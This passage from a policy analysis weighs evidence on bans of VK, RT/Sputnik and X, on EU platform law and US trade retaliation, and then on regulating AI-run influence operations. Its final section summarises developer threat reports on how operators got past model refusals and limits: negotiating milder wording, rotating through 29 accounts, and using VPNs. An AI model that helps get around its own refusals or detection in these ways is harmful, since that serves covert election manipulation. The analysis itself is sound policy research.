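A second study, *The Effects of Banning the Social Network VK in Ukraine* by Dek, Kononova and Marchenko, covers the whole country and a longer period. It analysed more than 300,000 Ukrainian profiles for a research centre accredited by NATO. According to Euromaidan Press' *Two important results of Ukraine’s ban of VKontakte Russian social network* (2019), these users wrote 101,000 posts a day before the ban and 38,000 on average afterwards, a fall of 62 percent. Daily posts dropped by about another 10,000 in April 2018. Two thirds of private personal accounts stopped posting.

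By contrast, only 39 of the 467 accounts that posted about ideological subjects left, or 8 percent. If these accounts came from the study's pre-ban sample of 75,089 users, they made up about 0.6 percent of it.

This seems to contradict Golovchenko's result that pro-Russian users were as affected as others, but the two studies probably describe different people. Someone who sympathised with Russia but used VK mainly to talk to friends and listen to music had little reason to put up with the inconvenience. The 467 accounts were in their group because they posted political material, so the people running them were activists or propagandists, whatever their sympathies.

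With most ordinary users gone, the remaining network became more political and more pro-Russian. Critics of the ban often cite this, but the size of the shift depends on how one reads a single sentence. Euromaidan Press reports that ideological posts increased "by 1.22 times" between two samples of about 300,000 posts each, while Kyryliuk gives the increase as 122 percent. Because the samples were equally large, the figure describes a share of posts, and it has to be combined with the fall in the total:

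| | Ideological share after the ban, relative to before | All posts after the ban, relative to before | Ideological posts after the ban, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share rose to 1.22 times its old level | 1.22 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Share rose by 122 percent | 2.22 | 0.38 | 0.84 |

On either reading, Ukrainians wrote fewer ideological posts on VK after the ban than before. The samples left out short posts, so this is a rough estimate.

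Many users moved to other services. DFRLab's *VK Vanishing in Ukraine?* reports figures from the research group Watcher showing that VK lost 3.7 million real users in Ukraine in the two weeks after the announcement, while Facebook gained 2.2 million. Propagandists could move too. Kyryliuk notes that by 2019 senior officials of Ukraine's security service were complaining that Russia used Facebook and Twitter for its information war.

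Kyryliuk concludes that the ban changed little, partly because VK was still among Ukraine's ten most visited sites in April 2019. But a site that starts near the top can lose most of its visitors and stay in the top ten, so a ranking is a poor measure of a decline.

### RT and Sputnik in the EU

On 2 March 2022, six days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik from television, the internet and social media. *Censorship in Democracy* (Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent, 2026) studies the effect on 146,633 Twitter users who wrote about the war. It compares users in Austria, France, Germany, Ireland and Italy with users in Britain and Switzerland, where the outlets were still available on Twitter. A language model classified each tweet as pro-Russian, neutral or anti-Russian.

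They used a triple-difference estimate. Within the EU, they compared users connected to the outlets with users who were not, before and after the ban. They then subtracted the same comparison for Britain and Switzerland, which removes any change that affected connected users everywhere. Connected users, who made up 6.2 percent of the sample, had interacted with RT or Sputnik, or with somebody who had.

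Connected EU users posted 21.7 percent fewer pro-Russian tweets than they otherwise would have, or about one fewer every nine days. Among all EU users, the fall was 13.6 percent relative to users outside the EU. This second estimate is less certain because it assumes that the war would otherwise have changed opinion equally inside and outside the EU. The arrival of refugees, for example, may have affected the EU more.

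Almost all of the overall fall came from tweets that never mentioned RT or Sputnik, because few people had cited either outlet. Caesmann and colleagues think the outlets had supplied other users with daily talking points. Consistent with this, the share of EU users' tweets on the outlets' five main topics of the day fell by 17 percent relative to users elsewhere.

An earlier version of the paper, *Censorship in Democracy* (Caesmann, Goldzycher and colleagues, 2024), reached a more pessimistic conclusion using English-language tweets and a different measure of their slant. It found that the effect faded in the second week and that the most active quarter of pro-Russian posters carried on as before. It also reported a 63 percent reduction in slant among users who had interacted with the outlets, but this was a change of about 0.04 standard deviations. The percentage is large because the average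 was close to zero on a scale where zero means neutral.

In the 2026 version, even users who had posted pro-Russian tweets on at least four of the eight days before the ban reduced their output, by 14.5 percent. The two versions differ on these most active users, and neither can settle the question because both cover only two weeks. Britain also banned the outlets on 18 March, which removed most of the comparison group.

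Evidence from Facebook covers a longer period and an audience that was especially receptive to Russian material. *Blocking the information war?* (Santos Okholm, Ebrahimi Fard and ten Thij, 2024) followed 492 public groups in nine countries, mostly far-right, anti-vaccine or conspiracy groups, for three months before and after the ban. Sharing of RT and Sputnik links collapsed. Pro-Russian outlets that the EU had not banned did not take their place, although their links were just as easy to share. The study had no comparison group outside the EU, but the drop came right after the ban took effect.

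### The audience that moved and the sites that stayed open

The clearest substitution appeared on YouTube, which blocked Russian state media worldwide on 11 March 2022. The block was YouTube's own decision and went further than the EU's law. *Information control on YouTube during Russia's invasion of Ukraine* (Golovchenko, Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) counted comments on ten banned Russian-language channels and ten other pro-Kremlin channels that stayed up.

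| Comments per day | Before | First ten days after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Banned channels | 12,517 | 23 |
| Pro-Kremlin channels that stayed up | 1,199 | 2,513 |

Comments on the surviving channels roughly doubled, but the gain of 1,314 a day replaced only about a tenth of the 12,494 a day that the banned channels lost. Even that share may be too high, because the "before" figure for the surviving channels dates from early February, and the invasion itself may have prompted some of the new comments. On the other hand, some viewers may have moved to channels outside the sample or to other platforms, and comments are only a rough guide to viewing.

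Something similar may have happened on Telegram. Among the 50 Telegram channels that the Facebook groups linked to most, the number spreading pro-Russian claims about Ukraine rose from 7 to 14. Santos Okholm and colleagues write in their summary that the ban increased sharing from alternative platforms, but in their analysis they say that this sharing was high throughout and that the ban did not raise it. The war alone could also have made pro-Russian channels more popular, so it is unclear how much the ban contributed to the rise.

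Internet providers blocked sanctioned outlets much less effectively than platforms did. ISD tested 58 sites linked to these outlets through the three largest providers in each of six countries. The providers blocked access in 247 of the 1,044 combinations of site and provider, or 24 percent.

| Country | Sites blocked by each provider, out of 58 |
|---|---|
| Germany | 25 to 33 |
| France | 14 to 28 |
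| Czech Republic | 17 at most |
| Poland | 9 at most |
| Italy | More than two thirds at one provider, none at the other two |
| Slovakia | None |

Slovakia's legal power to block such sites had expired in 2022, and its parliament did not renew it.

The sites did not have smaller audiences where blocking was more thorough. Five of them had more than 50,000 monthly visitors from Germany, where providers blocked the most, while none had more than 30,000 from Italy, where two of the three providers blocked nothing. Demand probably explains this difference better than blocking does, since RT publishes in German but not in Italian. The figures don't show how many Germans would have visited without a block.

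Most of the sites had fewer than 1,000 monthly visitors from any of the six countries. On X, about 2,450 accounts published 49,100 posts with links to the banned sites in May 2025, an average of 20 each. The people still spreading this material three years after the ban appear to be few and very active.

Platforms can enforce a block more effectively than internet providers can, which matters to any government considering one. Twitter worked out users' locations from several signals, not just their internet address, so a VPN alone was usually not enough to make the RT account reappear. An internet provider can only refuse to direct its own customers to a site. Most of the measured effect of the EU ban therefore comes from orders that large platforms obeyed.

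### X in Brazil

Brazil, by contrast, blocked X for defying court orders. The Supreme Court judge Alexandre de Moraes had ordered the company to block certain accounts, and X refused, closed its Brazilian office and named no legal representative. On 30 August 2024 he ordered internet providers to block the whole service. Anyone who used a VPN to reach X risked a fine of R$50,000 (about $9,000) a day, whereas Ukrainians could use VPNs freely.

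There is much less evidence on what users did after Brazil blocked X than there is for VK or RT, and it comes mainly from Bluesky, a similar rival service. *A Blue Start* (2025), a study of a large Bluesky dataset, shows a spike in new accounts and connections when the ban began. *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024) describes a mass migration of Brazilian users, but notes that the service grew mostly through such events and stagnated between them. Some of the new users may not have stayed, since only about 10 percent of Bluesky's registered users worldwide were active on an average day in December 2024, according to *Bootstrapping Social Networks* (2025).

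The number of people who joined Bluesky doesn't show how many Brazilians stopped using X, so we can't tell from these data what share were casual users who left and what share found a way back. VPN companies reported a surge in demand in the first days of the ban, but they have an interest in advertising it, and a large percentage increase from a small base could still mean that few users evaded it.

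The block failed on a large scale once, in mid-September, when X changed the firm that routes its traffic. Internet providers' blocks no longer matched X's addresses, so many Brazilians could open the site again. X said it had restored access inadvertently. The judge threatened heavy daily fines, and the block soon worked again.

Moraes lifted the ban on 8 October, after 39 days. By then X had named a representative, blocked the accounts and paid about $5 million in fines. The ban was far more effective at forcing a company to comply than Germany's attempt to fine Telegram. It worked because X wanted access to Brazil, one of its largest markets. A small country would have less leverage, and VK had nothing to gain by complying because Ukraine wanted to remove it for good.

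### Why a small obstacle reduces exposure

Golovchenko attributes the VK result to friction, the extra time and trouble a ban adds to each visit. Turning on a VPN takes only seconds, but people open a social network many times a day, often out of boredom, and a few seconds' delay is enough to make them open something else.

A ban can still work when 90 percent of users evade it. For example, in a hypothetical network of 1,000 users, 10 of them activists, the ban might make casual users visit less often without affecting the activists.

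| | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Casual users who still log on | 990 | 890 |
| Visits per casual user per day | 10 | 3 |
| Activists who still log on | 10 | 10 |
| Visits per activist per day | 10 | 10 |
| All visits per day | 10,000 | 2,770 |
| Activists' share of visits | 1.0% | 3.6% |

Nine out of ten users still log on, but visits fall by 72 percent. The activists are as active as before, so their share of visits more than triples. A researcher who looked only at the people still on the network would conclude that the ban had radicalised it, although no one in the example changed their views or posted more.

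Real networks probably lose more than this, because people use them to connect with each other. Dek and colleagues suggest that the second wave of departures from VK, in April 2018, consisted of people who had evaded the ban but left after noticing that their audience had gone.

Golovchenko gives three conditions for a ban to work this way. It must actually slow down access, users must have a similar service available, and the public must already know the banned service well. The last condition matters because banning an obscure site can draw attention to it.

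Nigeria blocked Twitter from June 2021 to January 2022. VPN use spread across the country, and the Indian rival Koo failed to keep the Nigerians who signed up, according to *How Language, Culture, and Geography shape Online Dialogue* (2024). The study attributes this to popular resistance to the ban and to the government's failure to keep supporting Koo. That is hard to reconcile with Golovchenko's view that political attitudes hardly affect how people respond to a block. Perhaps attitudes matter when much of the population opposes the ban, or when people's only alternative is a network none of their friends use.

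The inconvenience of getting around a ban is most likely to keep away casual readers, who come across false stories while looking for something else. An influence operation gains more from reaching them than from reaching people who already agree with it. But none of these studies measured whether anyone's beliefs changed. A ban also protects casual readers only on the service it covers, and in Ukraine many of them had moved to Facebook, where the propagandists could follow.

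### What the bans cost

Most of what Ukraine blocked was harmless. If ideological accounts made up 0.6 percent of VK users, more than 99 percent of the accounts the ban affected were used for something else. The same decree blocked Yandex's search engine, maps and taxi service. Kyryliuk adds that businesses lost a place to advertise and journalists lost a source of information from the parts of Ukraine outside government control. The human rights writer Coynash (2017) noted that the blocked sites also held evidence of Russia's military role in eastern Ukraine, which Russia denied. In Brazil, the block covered most of the municipal election campaign, so candidates and voters lost access to all of X, not only the accounts the judge objected to.

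The ban on RT and Sputnik was narrower, because it removed two publishers and left the platforms open. It may still have slightly damaged the EU's reputation for protecting free speech. Caesmann and colleagues told half of 900 people in Germany, France and Italy about the ban, and that half rated the EU's commitment to free speech and independent media 0.09 standard deviations lower than the rest did. The difference is significant only at the 10 percent level, so chance could explain it.

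Bans also tend to expand. The European Commission called its ban on Russian outlets "exceptional, targeted and temporary", according to IIEA's *Censorship and Foreign Propaganda in the EU*. The EU had added eleven more outlets by June 2023, and ISD counted 26 sanctioned entities two years later. In Ukraine, the information minister warned early in 2017 that a ban on Russian networks would lack a legal basis and tempt future leaders to use the same power. President Poroshenko imposed the ban by decree a few months later, without a court order.

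Less democratic governments can also block services and use the same arguments to justify it. Mchangama and Kosseff describe how Russia blocked the BBC, Deutsche Welle and Voice of America two days after the EU ban and accused them of spreading disinformation. Russia had censored the internet for years and might well have blocked them anyway, but the EU had just made a similar argument.

Russia has since deliberately made access inconvenient. According to Russia.Post, its censorship agency slowed YouTube down from mid-2024 until it was nearly unusable without a VPN, and blamed Google's equipment. Users left, much as Ukrainians had left VK. The state then made VPNs harder to use. In a poll by the Anti-Corruption Foundation, founded by the opposition politician Alexei Navalny, half of respondents had had trouble with VPNs, and most of those had to find a new one because theirs had stopped working.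 The foundation stresses that they kept looking. But the VK study suggests that many people will look less often each time, whether a ban blocks propaganda or independent news.

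## Effects beyond the border: jurisdiction, copying and retaliation

Unless a government blocks a service, most laws against manipulation need foreign companies to cooperate. In South Korea, foreign companies took almost four times as long as domestic ones to delete illegal election posts. EU countries also face a legal limit, because they have agreed not to regulate one another's online companies.

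### Who may regulate a platform in the EU

Under the e-Commerce Directive, an EU law from 2000, an online service answers mainly to the member state where it is established. Google, Meta and TikTok run their European businesses from Ireland, so Irish authorities supervise them. The rule spares companies from following 27 sets of national rules, but it gives Ireland, with about 5 million inhabitants, more say over Facebook than Germany has.

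Another member state can restrict a service only under these conditions:

1. The measure is necessary to protect public policy (which includes fighting incitement to hatred), public health, public security or consumers.
2. It targets "a given information society service" that harms or seriously threatens one of these interests, and it is proportionate.
3. The state has asked the home country to act, and the home country has not done enough.
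4. The state has notified the home country and the European Commission.

In urgent cases, a state may act first and notify afterwards.

Austria tested this exception with a law that took effect in 2021 and closely resembled NetzDG, including its deadlines. *The Digital Berlin Wall* (Mchangama and Alkiviadou, 2020), a report for the Danish think tank Justitia, quotes the Austrian government as saying it went ahead alone because EU legislation would take too long.

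Google, Meta and TikTok argued that the Austrian law could not apply to them, and on 9 November 2023 the EU's Court of Justice agreed in *Google Ireland* (C-376/22). It held that the exception covers measures against a particular service, not general duties for a whole category of services. The third condition requires a state to ask Ireland to deal with a company's failings, which it cannot do if its law binds every platform in advance. The judges also thought general national duties would defeat the purpose of having one home country in charge.

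The same reasoning applies to NetzDG, which also bound a whole category of networks. In March 2022 a Cologne court had already suspended, for Google and Meta, a later provision of the act requiring platforms to report certain criminal posts to the federal police. Yet Facebook had paid its German fines. The measured effects of NetzDG therefore come from a law that platforms obeyed even though they may have had good grounds to refuse. An EU country that passed a similar law now could not expect the same cooperation.

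The ruling still lets states act against one service over a specific problem if they meet the conditions. It doesn't protect companies based outside the EU, such as Telegram.

By then the DSA was replacing the national laws. It has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to all platforms since 17 February 2024. Austria repealed its law that February, and Germany repealed most of NetzDG in May, keeping little more than the duty to name a representative in Germany to receive legal papers.

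| | NetzDG | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for illegal posts | 24 hours or seven days | No fixed number of hours or days |
| What counts as illegal | Listed sections of the German criminal code | Anything illegal under EU law or a member state's law |
| Main supervisor | Germany's Federal Office of Justice | The home country, or the European Commission for the largest platforms |
| Maximum fine | €50 million | 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover |
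| Lawful posts that endanger an election | Not covered | The largest platforms must assess and reduce the risk |

Germany thus gave up its short deadlines in exchange for a stronger supervisor, higher fines and rules that cover more than illegal posts. The broader rules matter most against influence operations, because much of what they publish is lawful.

### One country or the whole world

In most documented cases, platforms did not respond to a national rule by applying one standard to all users. Such a rule could still have effects everywhere if platforms found a single standard simplest.

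| Rule or order | What the platform did | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| NetzDG, for posts that broke German law but not house rules | Blocked the post | Germany |
| Singapore's order of February 2020 against the page States Times Review | Facebook blocked the page | Singapore |
| EU ban on RT and Sputnik | Twitter withheld the accounts | EU |
| EU ban on RT and Sputnik | YouTube blocked Russian state media | Worldwide, by its own decision |
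| Canada's ad registry | Google stopped selling political ads | Canada |
| Canada's ad registry and similar laws elsewhere | Microsoft stopped selling political ads | Worldwide |

Platforms can easily hide a post in one country and keep their audience elsewhere. The two worldwide responses went further than the laws required. YouTube was responding to a war as well as to the EU, and Microsoft gave up a business it may not have valued much.

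Some authorities have asked for worldwide removal. After a Vienna court ruled against it, Facebook blocked insults against the Austrian politician Eva Glawischnig only in Austria. In October 2019 the Court of Justice held that EU law does not stop a national court from ordering removal worldwide, within the limits of international law. Australia's online safety regulator sought worldwide removal in April 2024, after X hid videos of a stabbing in a Sydney church only from Australian users. A federal judge declined to extend a temporary worldwide order, and the regulator dropped the case in June. Under the DSA, national authorities should limit an order's territorial reach to what is strictly necessary.

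National laws may have had more influence abroad through the companies' own rules. Mchangama and Alkiviadou argue that NetzDG and the laws modelled on it mattered less for their direct effects than for the pressure they put on platforms to enforce their own rules differently. In the first half of 2020, Facebook removed 2,308 items after NetzDG complaints and about 30 million posts worldwide under its own ban on hate speech. That year it also widened its definition of hate speech to include "harmful stereotypes".

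The timing fits their argument, but it doesn't show that the German law was the cause. Facebook's hate speech removals rose from 2.5 million in the first quarter of 2018 to over 20 million in the second quarter of 2020. Meanwhile, the share that Facebook found before anybody complained rose from 38 to 94.5 percent, so much of the increase probably came from better detection software. Other governments and advertisers were also pressing the company to remove more.

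### Counting the copies of NetzDG

Governments can also copy another country's law. *The Digital Berlin Wall* (Mchangama and Fiss, 2019), Justitia's first report on the subject, lists at least 13 countries, plus the EU, that had adopted or proposed laws similar to NetzDG. Egypt joined the list between the two reports, and the 2020 report added 11 more, for a total of 25 countries. The reports use ratings from Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors civil liberties, to class four of the 25 as free, 12 as partly free and nine as not free.

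Justitia mainly looked for laws that made platforms responsible for what users post. A law could qualify without any sign that its drafters had read the German one. The 11 countries added in 2020 fall into three groups:

| Link to NetzDG | Countries |
|---|---|
| Officials or legislators referred to it | Austria, Brazil, Kyrgyzstan, Turkey |
| Drafters drew on Singapore's law, and a Singaporean government paper had cited NetzDG | Cambodia, Nigeria |
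| Similar theme or content only | Ethiopia, Indonesia, Mali, Morocco, Pakistan |

The link through Singapore is weak because POFMA's ministerial orders have little in common with NetzDG's complaint procedure. Critics accused the senator behind Nigeria's bill of plagiarising POFMA, so Nigeria is better evidence of copying from Singapore than from Germany. Cambodia began work on its cybercrime law in 2010, seven years before NetzDG. The guidelines for platforms in Kenya, which is on the 2019 list, took effect in July 2017, three months before the German act, although the German bill was already public.

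Even politicians who cite a foreign law may have copied little from it. Malaysia's communications minister defended a law against fake news by wrongly claiming that Germany had one too. A Brazilian senator called his country's bill "clearly inspired" by the German act. The bill and the act both set a threshold of two million users, but the bill required platforms to remove fake accounts rather than illegal posts.

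Turkey is the strongest case of copying. A government spokesperson said that Germany had been the "starting point" for its law of July 2020, which made large platforms appoint a local representative and answer complaints within 48 hours. But EFF (2020), an American digital rights group, notes that Turkey was already blocking several hundred thousand websites, and that the bill followed allegedly insulting tweets about President Erdoğan's daughter and son-in-law. Unlike the German law, the Turkish law also lets courts slow a platform's traffic by up to 90 percent. The government would very likely have legislated anyway, though perhaps with different clauses and a weaker public justification.

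Mchangama and Fiss accept that several governments on their list already had harsh restrictions and might have tightened them without the German example. EFF cites Justitia's count, so its agreement is not independent confirmation. To estimate how many laws exist because of NetzDG, researchers would have to know how often such governments passed internet restrictions before 2017 and whether the rate rose faster than expected afterwards. Shared details, such as the two-million-user threshold that EFF also finds in a 2017 Russian law, can show where drafters got their wording, but not that there would have been no law without NetzDG.

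The total of 25 also includes bills that never took effect and laws that didn't last. Malaysia repealed its act in 2019. In June 2020 France's Constitutional Council struck down much of the Avia law, a content-removal law separate from the country's 2018 law on election falsehoods, objecting that its short deadlines and heavy penalties would push platforms to remove anything users reported. Kyrgyzstan's president sent a bill back to parliament for review.

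### American retaliation

Most of the regulated platforms are American, and the US government has treated European rules as a trade dispute. Its main tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US Trade Representative investigate whether a foreign practice burdens American commerce and then respond with tariffs, fees or restrictions on services. Retaliation can target sectors outside the dispute. In 冯 (2026), *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*, the trade consultant Yan Guangpu warns that European exporters with no connection to technology could face retaliation over the EU's platform rules.

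The threats have become more specific since August 2025, when President Trump warned of "substantial additional tariffs" on countries with digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. In November 2025 American officials linked relief from steel and aluminium tariffs to concessions on digital regulation, according to Agence Europe's *Washington ties any opening on steel and aluminium trade to EU concessions*. In December, after the EU fined X, the Trade Representative's office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies. CEPA's *USTR bares its claws on Euro tech rules* quotes a further warning that Washington would treat other countries with an "EU-style strategy" the same way. In April 2026 the Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, told Congress he hoped for "outcomes" on digital rules from South Korea and Australia as well as the EU, The Korea Times reported.

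In July 2026, 25 American lawmakers asked Trump to open trade investigations into European technology rules (Foo, 2026, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*). They named both the DSA and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, and on 24 July Trump announced a Section 301 investigation (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The fine that prompted the announcement therefore did not concern manipulation or illegal posts.

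A new investigation would take months, though Trump could revive an old investigation into digital taxes, according to Transport Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine*. No tariff aimed specifically at the DSA appears to have followed by early December 2026. In November the US proposed new tariffs on 14 trading partners, including the EU, but Stan (2026), *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU*, gives excess industrial capacity as the reason.

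The EU has so far avoided escalating. In August it extended the suspension of its countermeasures, according to EY's *Trade Talking Points* (2026). The 2025 trade agreement caps American tariffs on most EU goods at 15 percent. The agreement is fragile because the European Parliament wants to suspend it if the US has not met its commitments by the end of 2026, according to Steptoe's *The EU's upcoming tech sovereignty regulations could further disrupt US-EU trade negotiations*.

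Even an unused tariff threat matters because tariffs could cost far more than the fines. The EU exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. An extra one-percentage-point tariff on all of them would cost about €5.3 billion a year if trade stayed the same, 44 times the fine on X. American buyers would bear part of that cost, but European exporters would also lose sales.

The American government has also punished individuals. In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor. One was Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who championed the DSA. The others ran organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation: two heads of the German group HateAid, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index and Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Ahmed lived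 in the United States, and a federal judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining or deporting him. His organisation was still publishing reviews of DSA enforcement in September 2026.

Brazil faced harsher measures than Europe. In July 2025 the US revoked the visa of Alexandre de Moraes, the judge who had blocked X, and then froze any American assets he had. Trump also added 40 percentage points to tariffs on many Brazilian goods. He cited both the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro and Brazilian orders to American platforms, so nobody can say how much of the tariff was a response to the platform orders. The US lifted the sanctions on Moraes that December.

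Retaliation has changed some policies. Canada dropped a tax on digital companies in June 2025, hours before it was due to start, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. France has kept its digital tax since 2019 despite repeated threats against its wine. Both cases concern taxes, and a government may defend election rules more or less firmly than revenue. The EU has continued to fine American companies, but the public can't see which investigations officials postponed or never opened, so we can't tell from the number of fines whether the pressure worked.

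### Romania and the limits of a joint rule

The DSA gave the EU a chance to do what member states could not do alone, and the Romanian presidential election of 2024 was its first serious test on election interference. The Commission had published guidelines on election risks that March, and in October it asked TikTok how it was limiting the risks its recommendation system posed to elections. Neither step prevented Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom few voters had known weeks earlier, from winning the first round on 24 November.

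*The Great Data Standoff* (Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues, 2025) summarises the early evidence from journalists and Romanian intelligence. A network of accounts generated fake engagement, which led TikTok to suggest searches about the candidate. Influencers promoted an unnamed ideal candidate without disclosing that they were paid. Supporters also used TikTok's paid livestream gifts to amplify political content. The Romanian news site Snoop later reported that the National Liberal Party, a mainstream rival, had paid for the influencer campaign. If so, that part of the operation was domestic and did not have the effect its sponsor intended.

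On 5 December the Commission ordered TikTok to preserve its data on election risks, and a day later Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the vote. The Commission opened a formal investigation on 17 December, 23 days after the first round. Most regulators take longer, but the investigation still came too late to affect the vote. A year later the Commission had not decided whether TikTok had broken the law.

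Outside researchers could not easily settle the question either. The DSA lets approved researchers request internal data from large platforms, but they must specify the data they need without knowing what the platform holds. A Romanian researcher can apply through Romania's regulator, which must forward the application to the country where the platform is established, which for TikTok is Ireland. The rule that defeated Austria's law therefore also affects access to evidence under the DSA. Goanta and colleagues expect that the Irish and Dutch authorities will receive most requests and may be overwhelmed.

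The Commission issued its first DSA fine on 5 December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million. X had sold "verified" badges without meaningfully checking identity, left important information out of its ad library, and obstructed researchers who wanted public data. Each failing makes influence operations harder to detect, though none proves that X hosted one. The fine is 24 times what Germany collected from Facebook under NetzDG.

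On the same day, the Commission accepted binding promises from TikTok to improve its ad library, including fuller information on each ad and better search tools. TikTok had up to a year to carry them out. Hungarian monitors still got erratic results from the library in 2026, so the promises had not yet helped at the first election where researchers could check.

Most later enforcement has concerned other subjects. The largest DSA fine so far, €550 million in July 2026, was against the Chinese shopping site AliExpress for failing to stop sales of illegal products (Stan, 2026, *AliExpress fine*). The Commission has also made a preliminary finding against Meta over scam advertisements. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a review for Ahmed's organisation, focuses on children's safety and addictive design. Neither X nor AliExpress was fined for failing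 to protect an election.

Acting jointly gave the EU legal authority that Austria lacked over platforms based in Ireland, and fines large enough to matter to them. It also spread the burden of American retaliation across a market that the United States can't easily ignore. But the EU still could not reach a decision within a campaign of a few weeks, and the Commission did not have equal power over every service. Telegram reported about 41 million monthly users in the EU in early 2024, just below the 45 million threshold for direct supervision by the Commission, so its main supervisor was the telecoms regulator in Belgium, where the company had appointed its EU representative.

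## Which parts of an AI-run influence operation one country can regulate

The platform laws cover posts, ads and accounts, which appear only after somebody has planned a campaign and produced its material. If operators do that work with a commercial AI model, a government could also regulate the company that runs the model, and perhaps stop the campaign earlier. How much this helps depends largely on how easily the operators can switch to another model.

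### One operation from end to end

Most public evidence on AI-run influence operations comes from threat reports, in which AI developers describe customers they have banned. The main publishers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One of these operations contains every part a regulator might want to target.

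Anthropic linked an influence operation aimed mainly at Malaysia to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to an election manipulation platform. The operators used Claude to write the software, rewrite news articles and produce dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil society groups. The software used census data and millions of voter records to target voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies, and ran about 1,000 fake accounts on X. A fake news site called Malaysia Pulse republished articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets and presented them as independent Malaysian reporting. Anthropic found no evidence that the campaign spread to genuine communities.

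Each part of such an operation calls for a different kind of rule:

| Part | Possible national rule | Whom it binds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Duty to detect, ban and report covert campaigns | Developers that run their own models | Models running on the operator's own computers |
| Tool | Ban on selling fake accounts and fake engagement | The firm that sells them | Sellers abroad and tools built in-house |
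| Content | Labels and hidden marks on AI output | Developers, platforms and professional users | Copied or handwritten text, and marks that someone has removed |
| Operator | Criminal charges, register of foreign influence | People who run or pay for the campaign | People whose own government protects them |
| Accounts and platform | Duty to find and remove fake networks | Large platforms | Small platforms, private chats, the operator's own websites |
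| Audience | Corrections, blocking of an outlet | Platforms, broadcasters, internet providers | People who seek the material out |

### Bans by the model's developer

OpenAI and Anthropic already ban accounts that they connect to covert campaigns, though no law on influence operations requires them to. The EU comes closest to having such a law. Its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, lists large-scale manipulation among the risks that signatories should assess. Developers that breach the legal obligations underlying the code can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

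A developer can sometimes see a campaign before any post appears, because operators ask its model to choose targets, plan and draft material. Anthropic says this often lets it step in early. But a developer can't see what happens after the material leaves its service, so it has to rely on platforms and outside researchers for that. Anthropic also misses some campaigns, and it found a Russian operation in the Central African Republic only after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary company Wagner.

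The platform laws showed that a few large companies with legal departments are easier to regulate than thousands of anonymous users, and this applies to AI too. A handful of firms make the leading closed models, which customers can reach only through the developer's service. For most governments, though, these firms are foreign, and so are many of their customers. The Istanbul operation used an American model from Turkey to target Malaysians, so a Malaysian law covering accounts opened in Malaysia would have missed it.

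Facebook can hide a post in Singapore and leave it up elsewhere, but when an AI developer closes an account, the operator can no longer use it against any country. If the developer's home country required it to close accounts used for influence operations, the rule would protect voters in other countries too. Any other government would have to persuade the developer to police customers worldwide on its behalf.

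Google and Meta could drop political ads in the EU and keep the rest of their business there, but an AI developer has no separate product for influence operations to withdraw. It would have to comply, ignore the law or leave the country's market. Judging by X's return to Brazil, few developers would leave a large market over such a law, but a small country has less leverage.

The threat reports describe how operators reacted when a developer got in their way:

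| Operator | Obstacle | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Person linked to Chinese law enforcement | ChatGPT refused to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi | The campaign apparently went ahead without ChatGPT |
| Russian-speaking media coordinator in the Central African Republic | Claude refused to name real people as militants | Used anonymous sources instead |
| Istanbul platform | Claude refused parts of the work, including a defamatory dossier | Negotiated milder wording |
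| One man in rural Bangladesh making fake news for supporters of the Awami League party | Usage limits and detection | Rotated through 29 Claude accounts |
| Two groups probably based in China | OpenAI does not offer its models there | Used VPNs |

All of the operators in the table carried on in some form. But developers choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic calls its own examples notable rather than typical. An operator who gave up after the first refusal would be unlikely to appear in a report. The table shows that determined operators get around obstacles, as the ideological accounts on VK did, but not how many others the obstacles discouraged.

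A legal reporting duty could fill part of this gap by requiring developers to report how many accounts they banned for covert influence, how many users appealed, and how often the bans were wrong. The details of the duty would matter, since Facebook kept most complaints out of its NetzDG count by steering them through a different button. Wrongful bans matter because someone writing openly for a party, or translating a foreign newspaper, may send the same kind of prompts as a hidden operator. A Cornell computer scientist quoted by WDBO, an American radio station, objects that AI companies make "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. A law could supply some oversight, but a government could also use it to have its critics banned.

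Developers also have interests of their own. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts posing as Americans and blaming AI data centres for high electricity prices, a complaint that is awkward for OpenAI's business. The evidence that the operators hid their origin is fairly strong. They wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, hid their location and uploaded a work report about building accounts that platforms would not detect. But they also linked to genuine news stories, and many Americans sincerely hold the same view, so an outside check would be useful before anyone treats such a report as proof about a wider debate.

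### Models that no company can switch off

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it themselves, so its maker cannot see their prompts or cut off their access. A country can forbid its own firms to publish such models, but it cannot recall copies that people abroad have already downloaded.

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones differ:

| Estimate | Gap |
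|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
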